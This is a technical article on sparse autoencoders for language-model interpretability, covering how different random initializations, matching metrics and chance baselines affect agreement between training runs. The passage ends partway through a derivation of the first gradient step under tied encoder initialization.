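# How Initialization Affects Agreement Between Sparse Autoencoder Runs

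## What a sparse autoencoder run starts from and how two runs are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts a person can interpret. For each activation vector, the SAE computes a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and uses them as weights to rebuild the vector as a sum of learned directions. Each hidden unit of the SAE is called a latent, and the direction it adds to the sum is its atom. The atoms together form the dictionary.

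Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires choosing its starting weights. Two complete trainings, or runs, on the same data often end with different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found a counterpart in a second run for only 30% of the latents in a large SAE on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Agreement between runs can come from the data or from the starting weights, and telling which requires knowing what the runs had in common at the start. The amount of agreement also depends a good deal on how it is measured.

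### Why sparse directions

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer with $d$ dimensions represents more than $d$ features. This is possible if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once, so that they seldom interfere.

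If superposition is real, it should be possible to recover the features by finding a set of directions such that any activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) takes this approach. The set has more directions than the space has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of directions can produce the same vector. Only the sparsity requirement narrows the choice, and it may still leave more than one combination.

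### The network and its loss

Take an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $m$ latents. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the ReLU version computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$ and determines which inputs make it fire. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its atom. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

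$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, pushes coefficients toward zero. The penalty has a loophole: halve every coefficient, double the length of every atom, and the reconstruction stays the same at half the penalty. The usual recipe closes it by resetting each atom to length one after every training step.

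A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2.$$

Unit-length atoms are optional here, though Gao and colleagues kept them because doing so slightly lowered the error. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents (latents that have stopped firing on any input) to reconstruct the error the active ones leave.

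### What a run starts from

Before the first training step, a sparse autoencoder needs initial values for the encoder matrix, the decoder matrix, the two biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$, and the scale of the encoder vectors. In one experiment in *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which used 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations, each matrix has about 3.1 million entries.

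Gao and colleagues initialized the atoms as unit vectors in uniformly random directions and pointed each encoder vector in the same direction as its atom. They scaled the encoder so that reconstructions began at about the same magnitude as the inputs, but this turned out to have no effect or to be slightly harmful. They set $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. This counts as a random initialization, although only the directions are random and $b_{\text{pre}}$ comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues had only one matrix to initialize, because they kept the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder throughout training.

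Two runs with the same architecture and settings can differ in their starting weights, which activations they train on, and the order of those activations. Papers tend to use "seed", the number that fixes a program's random choices, to cover all three, which obscures differences in experimental design. Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights and trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using one sampling seed for all their runs.

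*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) varied the initial weights between runs but kept the batches the same. Brzozowski and Chung found this by reading the code, which uses one global random state to fix the batches for every run and separate seeds (42, 43 and 44 by default) for the weights. The original work on archetypal SAEs, a variant that builds its atoms from data points, did nearly the reverse. It varied the batches and fixed the starting dictionary, so agreement between its runs doesn't show the effect of changing that dictionary.

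These seed studies do not vary the data sample. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries learned from different data distributions, which is an even harder test because different distributions might require different atoms.

### Why runs can end in different places

Training on a convex loss leads to the same minimum loss from any starting point. The SAE loss is not convex, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they measured to its many local optima. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes the shape of the loss more exactly, using an approximation that holds when features are very sparse. Each pattern of which features activate which latents has its own region, where the loss is convex in the decoder if the encoder is fixed and convex in the encoder if the decoder is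 fixed, but not convex in both together.

Their smallest example has two features, along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two latents, only the stronger of which may fire. In the good solution, each latent represents one feature and the loss is zero. In the bad one, the first latent fires for both features and outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the second is dead. The squared error is ½ per feature, so the loss is 1, but the gradient is zero because the output is already the best single output for both features, the remaining error is perpendicular to it, and the dead latent receives no gradient. Which solution a run reaches plausibly depends on the encoder vectors' initial directions.

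Low loss doesn't guarantee that a run has found the true features either. Tang and colleagues show that with more latents than true features, many solutions reach zero on their approximate loss, and some of them match no true feature.

A theorem makes it credible, however, that data could determine a dictionary. Song and colleagues adapt it from older work on dictionary learning. Suppose that every input uses at most $k$ of the $m$ atoms, that reconstruction is perfect, and that no two different $k$-sparse codes give the same output. Then there is a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ sparse codes such that any two dictionaries fitting the resulting data must be the same up to the order and scale of their atoms. For 16 latents and $k=3$, the size of their synthetic test, that is 940,800 codes. Their TopK SAEs came close to the true dictionary with only 50,000 data points, so the number is clearly more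 than one needs. But for 4,096 latents and $k=20$ the formula gives roughly $10^{109}$, and real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem does not show that data determine the dictionary in any actual run.

Reordering the latents of a trained SAE doesn't change the function it computes, as long as each latent's encoder row, bias entry and atom move together. There are $m!$ such orderings of $m$ latents, so comparing latent 17 of one run with latent 17 of another is meaningless unless something tied the indices together. Differences in order are harmless, and matching the latents before any comparison removes them.

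When two runs learn different directions, they break down the same activation differently, and a description that a researcher wrote for a latent in one run may not fit any latent in the next. Gerasimov and colleagues emphasise an intermediate case, in which two runs cover the same low-dimensional subspace with different axes. Measures that compare runs atom by atom count this simply as disagreement.

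### Measures of agreement

Write $a_1,\dots,a_m$ for the atoms of run A and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ for those of run B. The Hungarian distance, named after the algorithm that finds the best assignment, is the average cosine distance under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$:

$$H(A,B) = \frac1m \min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^m \big(1 - \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\big).$$

A lower $H$ means the two runs are closer. Song and colleagues report a similar measure, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which averages $|\cos|$ under the best matching, so higher means closer. PW-MCC is never lower than $1-H$. Taking the absolute value is questionable for SAEs, because coefficients are almost always non-negative and an atom pointing the opposite way has the opposite effect. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* keeps the sign for SAEs and drops it only for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary.

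Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) gives up the one-to-one rule and lets each atom take its nearest neighbour:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j).$$

MMCS takes less computation, and Brzozowski and Chung use $1-\mathrm{MMCS}$ to follow the distance between runs during training. Its value depends on which run comes first. By a rough calculation, even two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions have an MMCS of about 0.13.

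A small case shows how the two can part. Let run A have the atoms $(1,0,0)$, $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and run B the atoms $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nearest neighbour of both $a_1$ and $a_2$ is $b_1$, and the MMCS from A to B is $(1+0.8+1)/3 \approx 0.93$. A one-to-one matching can use $b_1$ only once. The best one pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, for an average of $(1+0.6+1)/3 \approx 0.87$ and a Hungarian distance of 0.13. The nearest-neighbour score from A to B does not reflect the fact that nothing in run A is close to $b_2$.

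Many papers report the fraction of latents whose match reaches some cosine threshold instead of an average. The matching rule can matter more for this fraction than for an average. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* adds an "exclusive" rule, which counts a pair only if neither atom has any other partner above the threshold. The fractions for the two dictionaries above are as follows.

| Threshold | Nearest neighbour, A to B | One-to-one | Exclusive |
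|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the same pair of runs agrees completely, mostly or hardly at all, depending on the measure of agreement. The share of exclusive matches rises with the threshold because a stricter threshold removes competing matches.

On real dictionaries, the gap between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching seems small. Paulo and Belrose found that switching between them left the share of matched latents almost unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched under the two rules had an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.978. Nearest-neighbour matching is still always the more permissive rule. *SharedSAE* (2026), which correlates the coefficients of latents across separately trained SAEs, treats its unconstrained best match as an upper bound for any one-to-one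 assignment.

The share of latents that match also depends on which weights are compared. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only atoms. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on encoder vectors and once on atoms, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. The stricter test is useful because two latents with similar atoms may not fire on the same inputs. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) matched latents by their atoms across public SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. Even above a cosine of 0.9, the matched latents often fired most strongly at different places in the text. Those SAEs differed in width or sparsity, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens between two runs of one recipe.

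With many runs one can score each latent separately. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, took one as the anchor, and estimated for each of its atoms a reappearance probability over the other $N=95$:

$$\hat p_i = \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i, b^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $b^{(k)}_j$ is atom $j$ of run $k$. They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i \ge 0.95$, which means at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if $\hat p_i \le 0.05$, at most 4. The average of $\hat p_i$ over latents is just the average nearest-neighbour share between the anchor and the other runs. What the extra runs buy is the spread. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the latents always return and half never do, or that every latent returns half the time, and a single pair of runs cannot tell these apart.

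### Why thresholds do not convert

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and 0.9 is about 26. Projecting one unit atom onto another at a cosine of 0.7 keeps just under half its squared length. Converting the share of matches above 0.7 into the share above 0.9 requires knowing how the cosines are distributed between the two thresholds. Suppose every matched cosine is 0.8 in one pair of runs, while in another pair half are 0.95 and half are 0.2. The first pair shows more agreement than the second at a threshold of 0.7 (100% against 50%) but less at 0.9 (0% against 50%).

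This problem may be less severe with real data. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the stable share fell for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. They used one matching rule and one base model, however. Between studies, the matching rule, the weights compared and the handling of dead latents can all change along with the threshold, and a large activation mean can raise cosines between atoms built from uncentred data. Without an auxiliary loss, a latent that never fires gets no gradient, so its atom should stay where it started. It would then usually count as a mismatch if the two runs started from independent draws, and as a perfect match if they started from identical weights.

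## Random initialization and how far independent runs converge

Two runs with independently drawn random starting weights share only their architecture at the first training step, so any agreement between their atoms at the end must have come from training. Independent starts are therefore the baseline for judging every other kind of initialization. They do not quite isolate the effect of the data, though, because studies that vary the starting weights usually keep the data order the same.

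### The usual random draws

Kaiming initialization draws each entry of a weight matrix independently, with mean zero and variance $2/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Xavier initialization instead uses variance $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$. In both, the entries can be normally or uniformly distributed. Both are meant to stop signals from growing or shrinking across many layers, which is hardly a concern in an SAE with one hidden layer. Orthogonal initialization takes a matrix of normal entries and adjusts it so that its rows or columns, whichever are fewer, are perpendicular and equally long. The simplest rule draws each atom as a unit vector in a uniformly random direction. Gao and colleagues used this rule, and Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) assume it in their proofs in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*.

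Kaiming, Xavier, orthogonal and random unit vector initialization are nearly equivalent when atoms have length one. Kaiming and Xavier differ only in scale, which normalising the atoms removes. A vector of independent normal entries points in a uniformly random direction, so the normal versions of both rules give exactly the same distribution of atoms as random unit vectors. Uniform entries make some directions slightly more likely, but in 768 dimensions the effect on typical cosines is negligible. Orthogonal initialization makes the 768 rows of the decoder perpendicular, since 4,096 atoms cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. This spreads the atoms a little more evenly, reducing the root-mean-square cosine between two atoms of one run from 0.036 to about 0.033. Each atom taken alone still points in a random direction, so two independent runs begin as far apart as they do under the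 other rules.

The encoder keeps its scale. With 768 inputs and 4,096 latents, Kaiming gives encoder vectors a length of about 1.4 and Xavier about 0.56. In a TopK SAE with zero biases, multiplying all encoder vectors by the same constant changes the size of the coefficients but not which latents fire.

All this suggests that the choice among the four rules matters little for agreement, but that is an inference. Most of the evidence on independent starts comes from Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. None of these three studies compares one rule with another, and Paulo and Belrose do not name the distribution they used. A direct test would train several runs under each rule on the same data in the same order. It would also either start the encoder as a copy of the decoder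 in every run or do so in none, since that choice probably changes the start more than any of the four rules does.

### The chance baseline

If training had no effect, two dictionaries would agree only as much as random ones do. To calculate this baseline, we compare one fixed atom $a$ of run A with the $m$ atoms of run B, which have independent, uniformly random directions. If we rotate the coordinate system so that $a$ lies along the first axis, the cosine between $a$ and an atom of run B is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the $d$ coordinates sum to one and have the same mean, so the mean squared cosine is $1/d$. The cosine has mean zero, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d=768$. For $d$ this large, the distribution is close to normal.

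The nearest atom is the one with the largest of $m$ such cosines. The probability that all of them stay below $t$ is

$$P\Big(\max_j \cos(a,b_j) \le t\Big) \approx \Phi\big(t\sqrt{d}\big)^m,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to one half gives the median. Writing $u = t\sqrt d$, and using the fact that $\Phi(u)$ must be very close to one,

$$1-\Phi(u) \approx \frac{\ln 2}{m} = \frac{0.693}{4096} \approx 0.00017, \qquad u \approx 3.58, \qquad t \approx \frac{3.58}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.129.$$

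The mean is slightly higher, at 0.130. This mean is the same for every atom of run A, so it is also the MMCS of about 0.13 given earlier for two sets of random directions. The baseline rises slowly with width and would reach 0.15 with 32,768 atoms in the same space.

At a cosine threshold of 0.7, the share of matches expected by chance is effectively zero. The probability that two random directions have a cosine of 0.7 or more is below $(1-0.7^2)^{d/2}$, which is about $10^{-112}$ for $d=768$. Two dictionaries of 4,096 atoms each form about 17 million pairs, so the probability that even one pair matches by chance is less than $10^{-105}$. The share of matches above 0.7 therefore doesn't need a comparison with chance, unlike an average cosine.

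Lim and colleagues report average nearest-neighbour cosines for TopK SAEs on four language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 small and three models from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The chance column below gives the result of the calculation above for each size.

| Base model | Dimensions | Atoms | Chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 8,192 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
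| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 16,384 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

These runs moved toward each other. But the chance column describes random directions, and trained atoms are not spread evenly over the sphere. If activations favour a few broad directions, atoms in both runs may lean toward them, which would raise their cosines even if they don't represent the same features. A measured cosine of 0.8 is 0.66 above chance, but we can't attribute that whole difference to shared features.

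### How a random latent comes to represent a feature

By the same calculation, the best aligned of 4,096 random latents starts with a cosine similarity of about 0.13 to a given feature in the data, and the second best starts at about 0.12. Chen and colleagues work out how such a small alignment can grow in a simplified SAE with artificial data.

In their model each activation is a sum of a few features out of $n$, with non-negative coefficients, and the features themselves point in random directions. Each latent has a single vector $w$ that serves as both encoder vector and atom. It begins at a uniformly random point on the unit sphere. A fixed negative bias $b$ keeps the latent mostly silent unless $w\cdot x$ is large. The output of the SAE is scaled down so far that the reconstruction is practically zero and the latents do not affect one another. Each training step is then

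$$w \leftarrow \frac{w+\eta g}{\lVert w+\eta g\rVert}, \qquad g=\sum_{\ell}\varphi(w\cdot x_\ell;\,b)\,x_\ell,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varphi$ is large for inputs that make the latent fire and small for the rest. The step pulls $w$ toward a weighted average of the inputs on which it fires.

When $w$ leans slightly toward a feature $v$, inputs that contain $v$ are slightly more likely to get past the bias and make the latent fire. The average of the inputs that make it fire therefore leans toward $v$ more than $w$ did, and after the step the latent fires even more selectively. In the proof, the cosine between $w$ and $v$ grows from the order of $1/\sqrt d$ to nearly one within a number of steps that does not increase with $d$.

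The early steps could also amplify the wrong feature, or a mixture. To rule this out, the proof needs a latent that starts with a clear preference. The features have length about $\sqrt d$, so the projection of a random $w$ onto any one of them is typically about 1. With $m$ latents, Chen and colleagues show that every feature $v_i$ has its own latent with

$$\langle v_i,w\rangle \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2\ln(m/n)}, \qquad \max_{j\ne i}|\langle v_j,w\rangle| \le \sqrt2\,(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt{2\ln n},$$

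where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The left-hand bound exceeds the right-hand one only if $m$ is well above $n^3$. For 1,000 features, that would take more than a billion latents.

The recovery theorem also requires that features in the data appear about equally often and with enough strength, and that any two rarely appear together. In simulations, recovery dropped sharply once the fraction of one feature's inputs that also contained a particular second feature came near $1/\sqrt n$. The bias must also lie in a certain range. If all the conditions hold, then with high probability every feature ends up with at least one latent whose cosine to it approaches one.

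This is close to the best case for random initialization. Two independent runs would each recover all $n$ features and would differ only in which latent learned which feature, and matching removes that difference. The theorem doesn't imply that the two whole dictionaries agree, because it doesn't cover where the other $m-n$ latents end up, and those are nearly all the latents when $m$ exceeds $n^3$. It also doesn't cover training with TopK or an L1 penalty.

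The proof's main omission is competition between latents. At a normal output scale, the gradient depends on the error $x-\hat x$ instead of on $x$. Once one latent represents $v$, the reconstruction contains $v$ and the error no longer does, so the gradient barely pulls the other latents toward $v$. This keeps them from duplicating the first latent and makes far better use of the width. With three features per input and latents that fire 1% of the time, the theorem would require about a million latents per feature. In simulations with competition, Chen and colleagues needed no more than three. They leave the analysis of this case open.

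Competition between latents could plausibly both help and hurt agreement between runs. It lets latents find features that no other latent has learned, but it also makes what each latent learns depend on what the others learned before it. If a latent settles early on a blend of two features, it removes part of both from the error, and the other latents train on what remains. TopK makes latents compete more directly, since a latent outside the top $k$ for an input gets no gradient from the reconstruction of that input. These are reasonable guesses about how a random start could have a lasting effect, but confirming them would take a record of individual latents from initialization to the end of training, and none of the four studies here provides one.

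Chen and colleagues compared runs on a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three random initializations and about 66,000 latents. TopK produced the fewest latents with a counterpart in both other runs. L1 training produced more, and their own method, which adjusts each latent's bias to reach a target firing rate, usually fell in between. But the comparison covers only the top 0.3% (about 200) or 0.05% (about 33) of latents, ranked by how strongly or how selectively they fire, and this is too few to characterise a dictionary.

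### Measured agreement between independent runs

Paulo and Belrose trained their main pair of SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. Only 42% of latents had a counterpart in the other run under their strict rule, which compares encoder vectors as well as atoms. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a wider SAE, with 131,000 latents, and in their tests overlap fell as width increased.

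Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more runs on Pythia-160M. With nine in total, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So the latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are, with many recurring often and a large minority almost never. Paulo and Belrose also found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline in the unmatched share as runs are added better than one that falls to zero, though nine runs are not much to extrapolate from.

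Some latents that don't reappear in another run are still interpretable. One had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to its assigned partner in the other run, and no other latent in that run was close to it. Yet a description of it as responding to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 out of 1 when used to predict where it fires.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$, on the residual stream (the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to) at layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens for each. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near that average. Many were stable, reappearing in almost every run, while a smaller group were unstable and reappeared in almost none. In what looks like the same setting, the paper gives the stable share as both 45% and 52%, and the unstable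 share as both 8% and 10%.

The difference between 75% on GPT-2 and 42% on Pythia does not show that GPT-2 is easier to decompose reproducibly. Gerasimov and colleagues classified 57% of latents as stable on Pythia-160M itself, at layer 7 with 32,768 latents. A stable latent reappears at least 95% of the time, so the mean reappearance rate must be at least 54%, well above 42%. Their rule compares only atoms, and the two groups also took activations from different places in the model and used different training data. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two Pythia results.

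Longer training makes runs agree more, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Across other models, layers and widths, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in one Gemma-2 2B setting to 47% in one Pythia-160M setting.

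Lim and colleagues tracked convergence during training, using three runs on Pythia-70m with checkpoints between 50 million and a billion tokens. They count a latent as stable if it has a match in both other runs. With $k=64$, the stable share rose along an S-shaped curve to 64%. Since random dictionaries have no matches above 0.7, all of this agreement is convergence. The final share was 56% with $k=128$ and only 3% with $k=256$. With $k=256$, 69% of the latents were dead, but counting only live latents raised the share only to about 16%. How far independent runs converge on the same model and data therefore depends heavily on $k$.

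All three studies fixed the data order, so differences between runs came from the starting weights, apart from any small numerical nondeterminism in the hardware. Agreement is harder to attribute because the runs shared both the data and their order. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably makes their runs easier to match, but they did not test changing it.

### Two controls on the agreement

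Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and most were unstable. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so a convincing description is no evidence that a latent would reappear in another run.

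SAEs on the untrained model did not agree, so neither the training procedure nor a shared data order is enough to make runs agree. The agreement depends on structure that GPT-2 acquired in training. A shared order might still help runs agree when that structure is present, but this control can't test that.

Lim and colleagues used a different control, applying the same random rotation to every atom in one run's dictionary and comparing the result with another run's dictionary. The rotation preserves the cosines between atoms within the dictionary, including those in any tight clusters, but destroys the correspondence between the runs. After the rotation, no pair of atoms across the two dictionaries reached a cosine of 0.7.

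That result was almost guaranteed, because a random rotation sends each atom to a uniformly random direction, whatever the dictionary looked like before. The chance calculation above therefore applies, and for 8,192 atoms in 512 dimensions, the probability of even one match is less than $10^{-66}$. The control confirms that clustering inside a dictionary cannot produce matches by itself, but it does not rule out broad directions shared by both runs, because the rotation also destroys that alignment.

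The rotation was more informative for its original purpose, which was to test whether density alone explained why "neighbor crowding" predicts which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues define crowding as the mean cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same run. They had found that it predicted stability with a score of 0.816, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the rotated comparison, no pair passed 0.7, so they labelled the closest pairs as stable instead. Crowding then predicted the labels no better than chance (0.501).

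For stable latents with $k=64$ or 128, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This is better evidence than cosines alone that matched latents do the same job. At least for these runs, it answers the worry that similar atoms might fire on different inputs. It also makes it unlikely that most matches reflect only a broad direction common to all activations.

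### When training fixes a subspace but not its axes

Some disagreement may have a simple geometric cause. Suppose part of each activation lies in a plane, and an SAE has four latents for it, with atoms $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Let each encoder vector equal its atom. Then for any $x$ in the plane,

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)\,u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u\cdot x)(-u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)\,v + \mathrm{ReLU}(-v\cdot x)(-v).$$

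The reconstruction is perfect, and at most two latents fire. The equation still holds if all four atoms are rotated by the same angle, so the reconstruction loss is the same at every angle and its gradient does not push the atoms toward any particular one. Two runs can therefore find the same plane but end up with different axes, depending on their starting weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic test of this idea. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a shared plane (a rank-2 subspace). Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different initializations recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in nearly every run. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. The same difference appeared at other ranks and sparsity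 levels.

Turning the axes within a plane cannot fully explain a figure as low as 0.25. The threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, and two of the four-armed crosses described above are never more than 45 degrees apart, so they would always count as matching. Even twenty latents pointing in random directions within the plane would fail to include a match only about 0.3% of the time. Either few latents remained in the plane, or many pointed partly out of it and mixed in other features. The measurements do not rule this out. The latents matched to the 20 features filled fewer directions than the others did, and their subspace was more similar across runs than chance would predict, but neither result means that they lay in the plane.

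The synthetic data were generated from 20 known directions, and Gerasimov and colleagues were able to partly recover these true features after training. They selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent had fired, added that latent's atom back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's own atoms were, so the data contained information about the individual directions that SAE training had not used. When the researchers froze the recovered atoms and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction did not improve, which suggests that the loss barely favors the true directions over the learned ones. In this example, the failure to determine the features comes from the loss rather than the data. The recovery method requires knowing the number of hidden features in advance, so it is not a practical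 fix for real SAEs.

Unstable latents in the GPT-2 runs show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of their atoms, which is roughly the number of dimensions a set of vectors fills. Unstable atoms filled about 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable atoms filled about 80%. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also approximated those of another run well. Some of that overlap is expected by chance, since a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions captures on average 59% of the variance of any set of atoms. The similarity is therefore more informative for small subspaces than for large ones.

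The ambiguity would reduce matches more in a subspace of about 450 dimensions than in a plane. One of these SAEs has roughly 1,300 unstable latents, and two independent sets of 1,300 random directions in 450 dimensions would have nearest-neighbour cosines of only about 0.16. A change of axes could therefore eliminate nearly all matches at 0.7, even if both runs had found the same subspace.

The loss also constrains unstable latents only weakly. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many of them harmed the reconstruction much less. If changing a latent's direction affects the loss so little, the initialization could determine that direction. The sparsity results are consistent with this. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, the unstable share grew from 5% to 12%, as one would expect if a looser limit lets more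 combinations of latents reconstruct the same activation.

The crowding result is harder to reconcile with the shared-subspace explanation. Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours reappeared more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because many similar atoms should leave room for rotation. Activations also agreed best in the most crowded regions, so these atoms were not just loose matches to whatever direction lay nearby. The two findings can both be true if unstable atoms share a large subspace without being close to one another in it. But neither study measured crowding and subspace membership on the same latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that a shared subspace can produce instability, not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

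## Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder

A random draw of the atoms leaves open where the encoder vectors start. They can be drawn independently, or copied from the decoder by setting

$$W_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

before the first training step and then training both matrices freely. With the copy, each latent starts out firing on inputs that resemble its own atom.

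Researchers often call this "tied initialization", which is easy to confuse with the tied weights of Cunningham and colleagues, who kept the encoder equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training. Tied initialization sets them equal only at the start, and they can diverge from the first gradient step. Gao and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote and mention that Anthropic presented the same strategy at about the same time. Anthropic described it in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, its series of informal research notes.

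### The reported effect on dead latents

Both groups initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose for reasons unrelated to agreement between runs. Gao and colleagues wanted to prevent dead latents, which they defined as those that had not fired for 10 million tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. With both this initialization and the auxiliary loss, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4.

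The 90% and 7% figures come from different SAEs, and the second reflects both countermeasures, so the drop between them doesn't measure the effect of copying. A more careful test used SAEs with 2 million latents and $k=32$, trained on GPT-2 small. With either countermeasure or both, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike. Gao and colleagues credit most of the reduction to the combination and show the separate effects only as curves. In another test, with about 128,000 latents, copying substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

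Anthropic trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without any procedure for reviving them. But the new recipe also changed the penalty and let the atoms vary in length, which the team thought was its most important change. The team had not tested every decision separately.

Anthropic kept the rule in June 2024 for both TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs (a variant that separates whether a latent fires from how strongly). *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) gave a scaled version, $W_{\text{enc}} = \tfrac{d}{m}W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$ for $d$ dimensions and $m$ latents. The scaling plausibly addresses a problem reported in the April note, where the initial reconstruction error grew with the number of latents. When a network reconstructs something other than its own input, the recipe draws the encoder independently of the decoder. It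 also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, which the team considered important for avoiding dead latents. So this recipe doesn't isolate the effect of copying either.

### The first gradient step

The effect of copying is easiest to see in a TopK SAE with $k=1$. Suppose it has 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, all biases are zero, and every atom and encoder vector has length one. Take an input $x$, also of length one. The latent with the largest coefficient fires. Call its encoder vector $w$, its atom $a$ and its coefficient $z = w\cdot x$. The error is $e = x - za$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two vectors by

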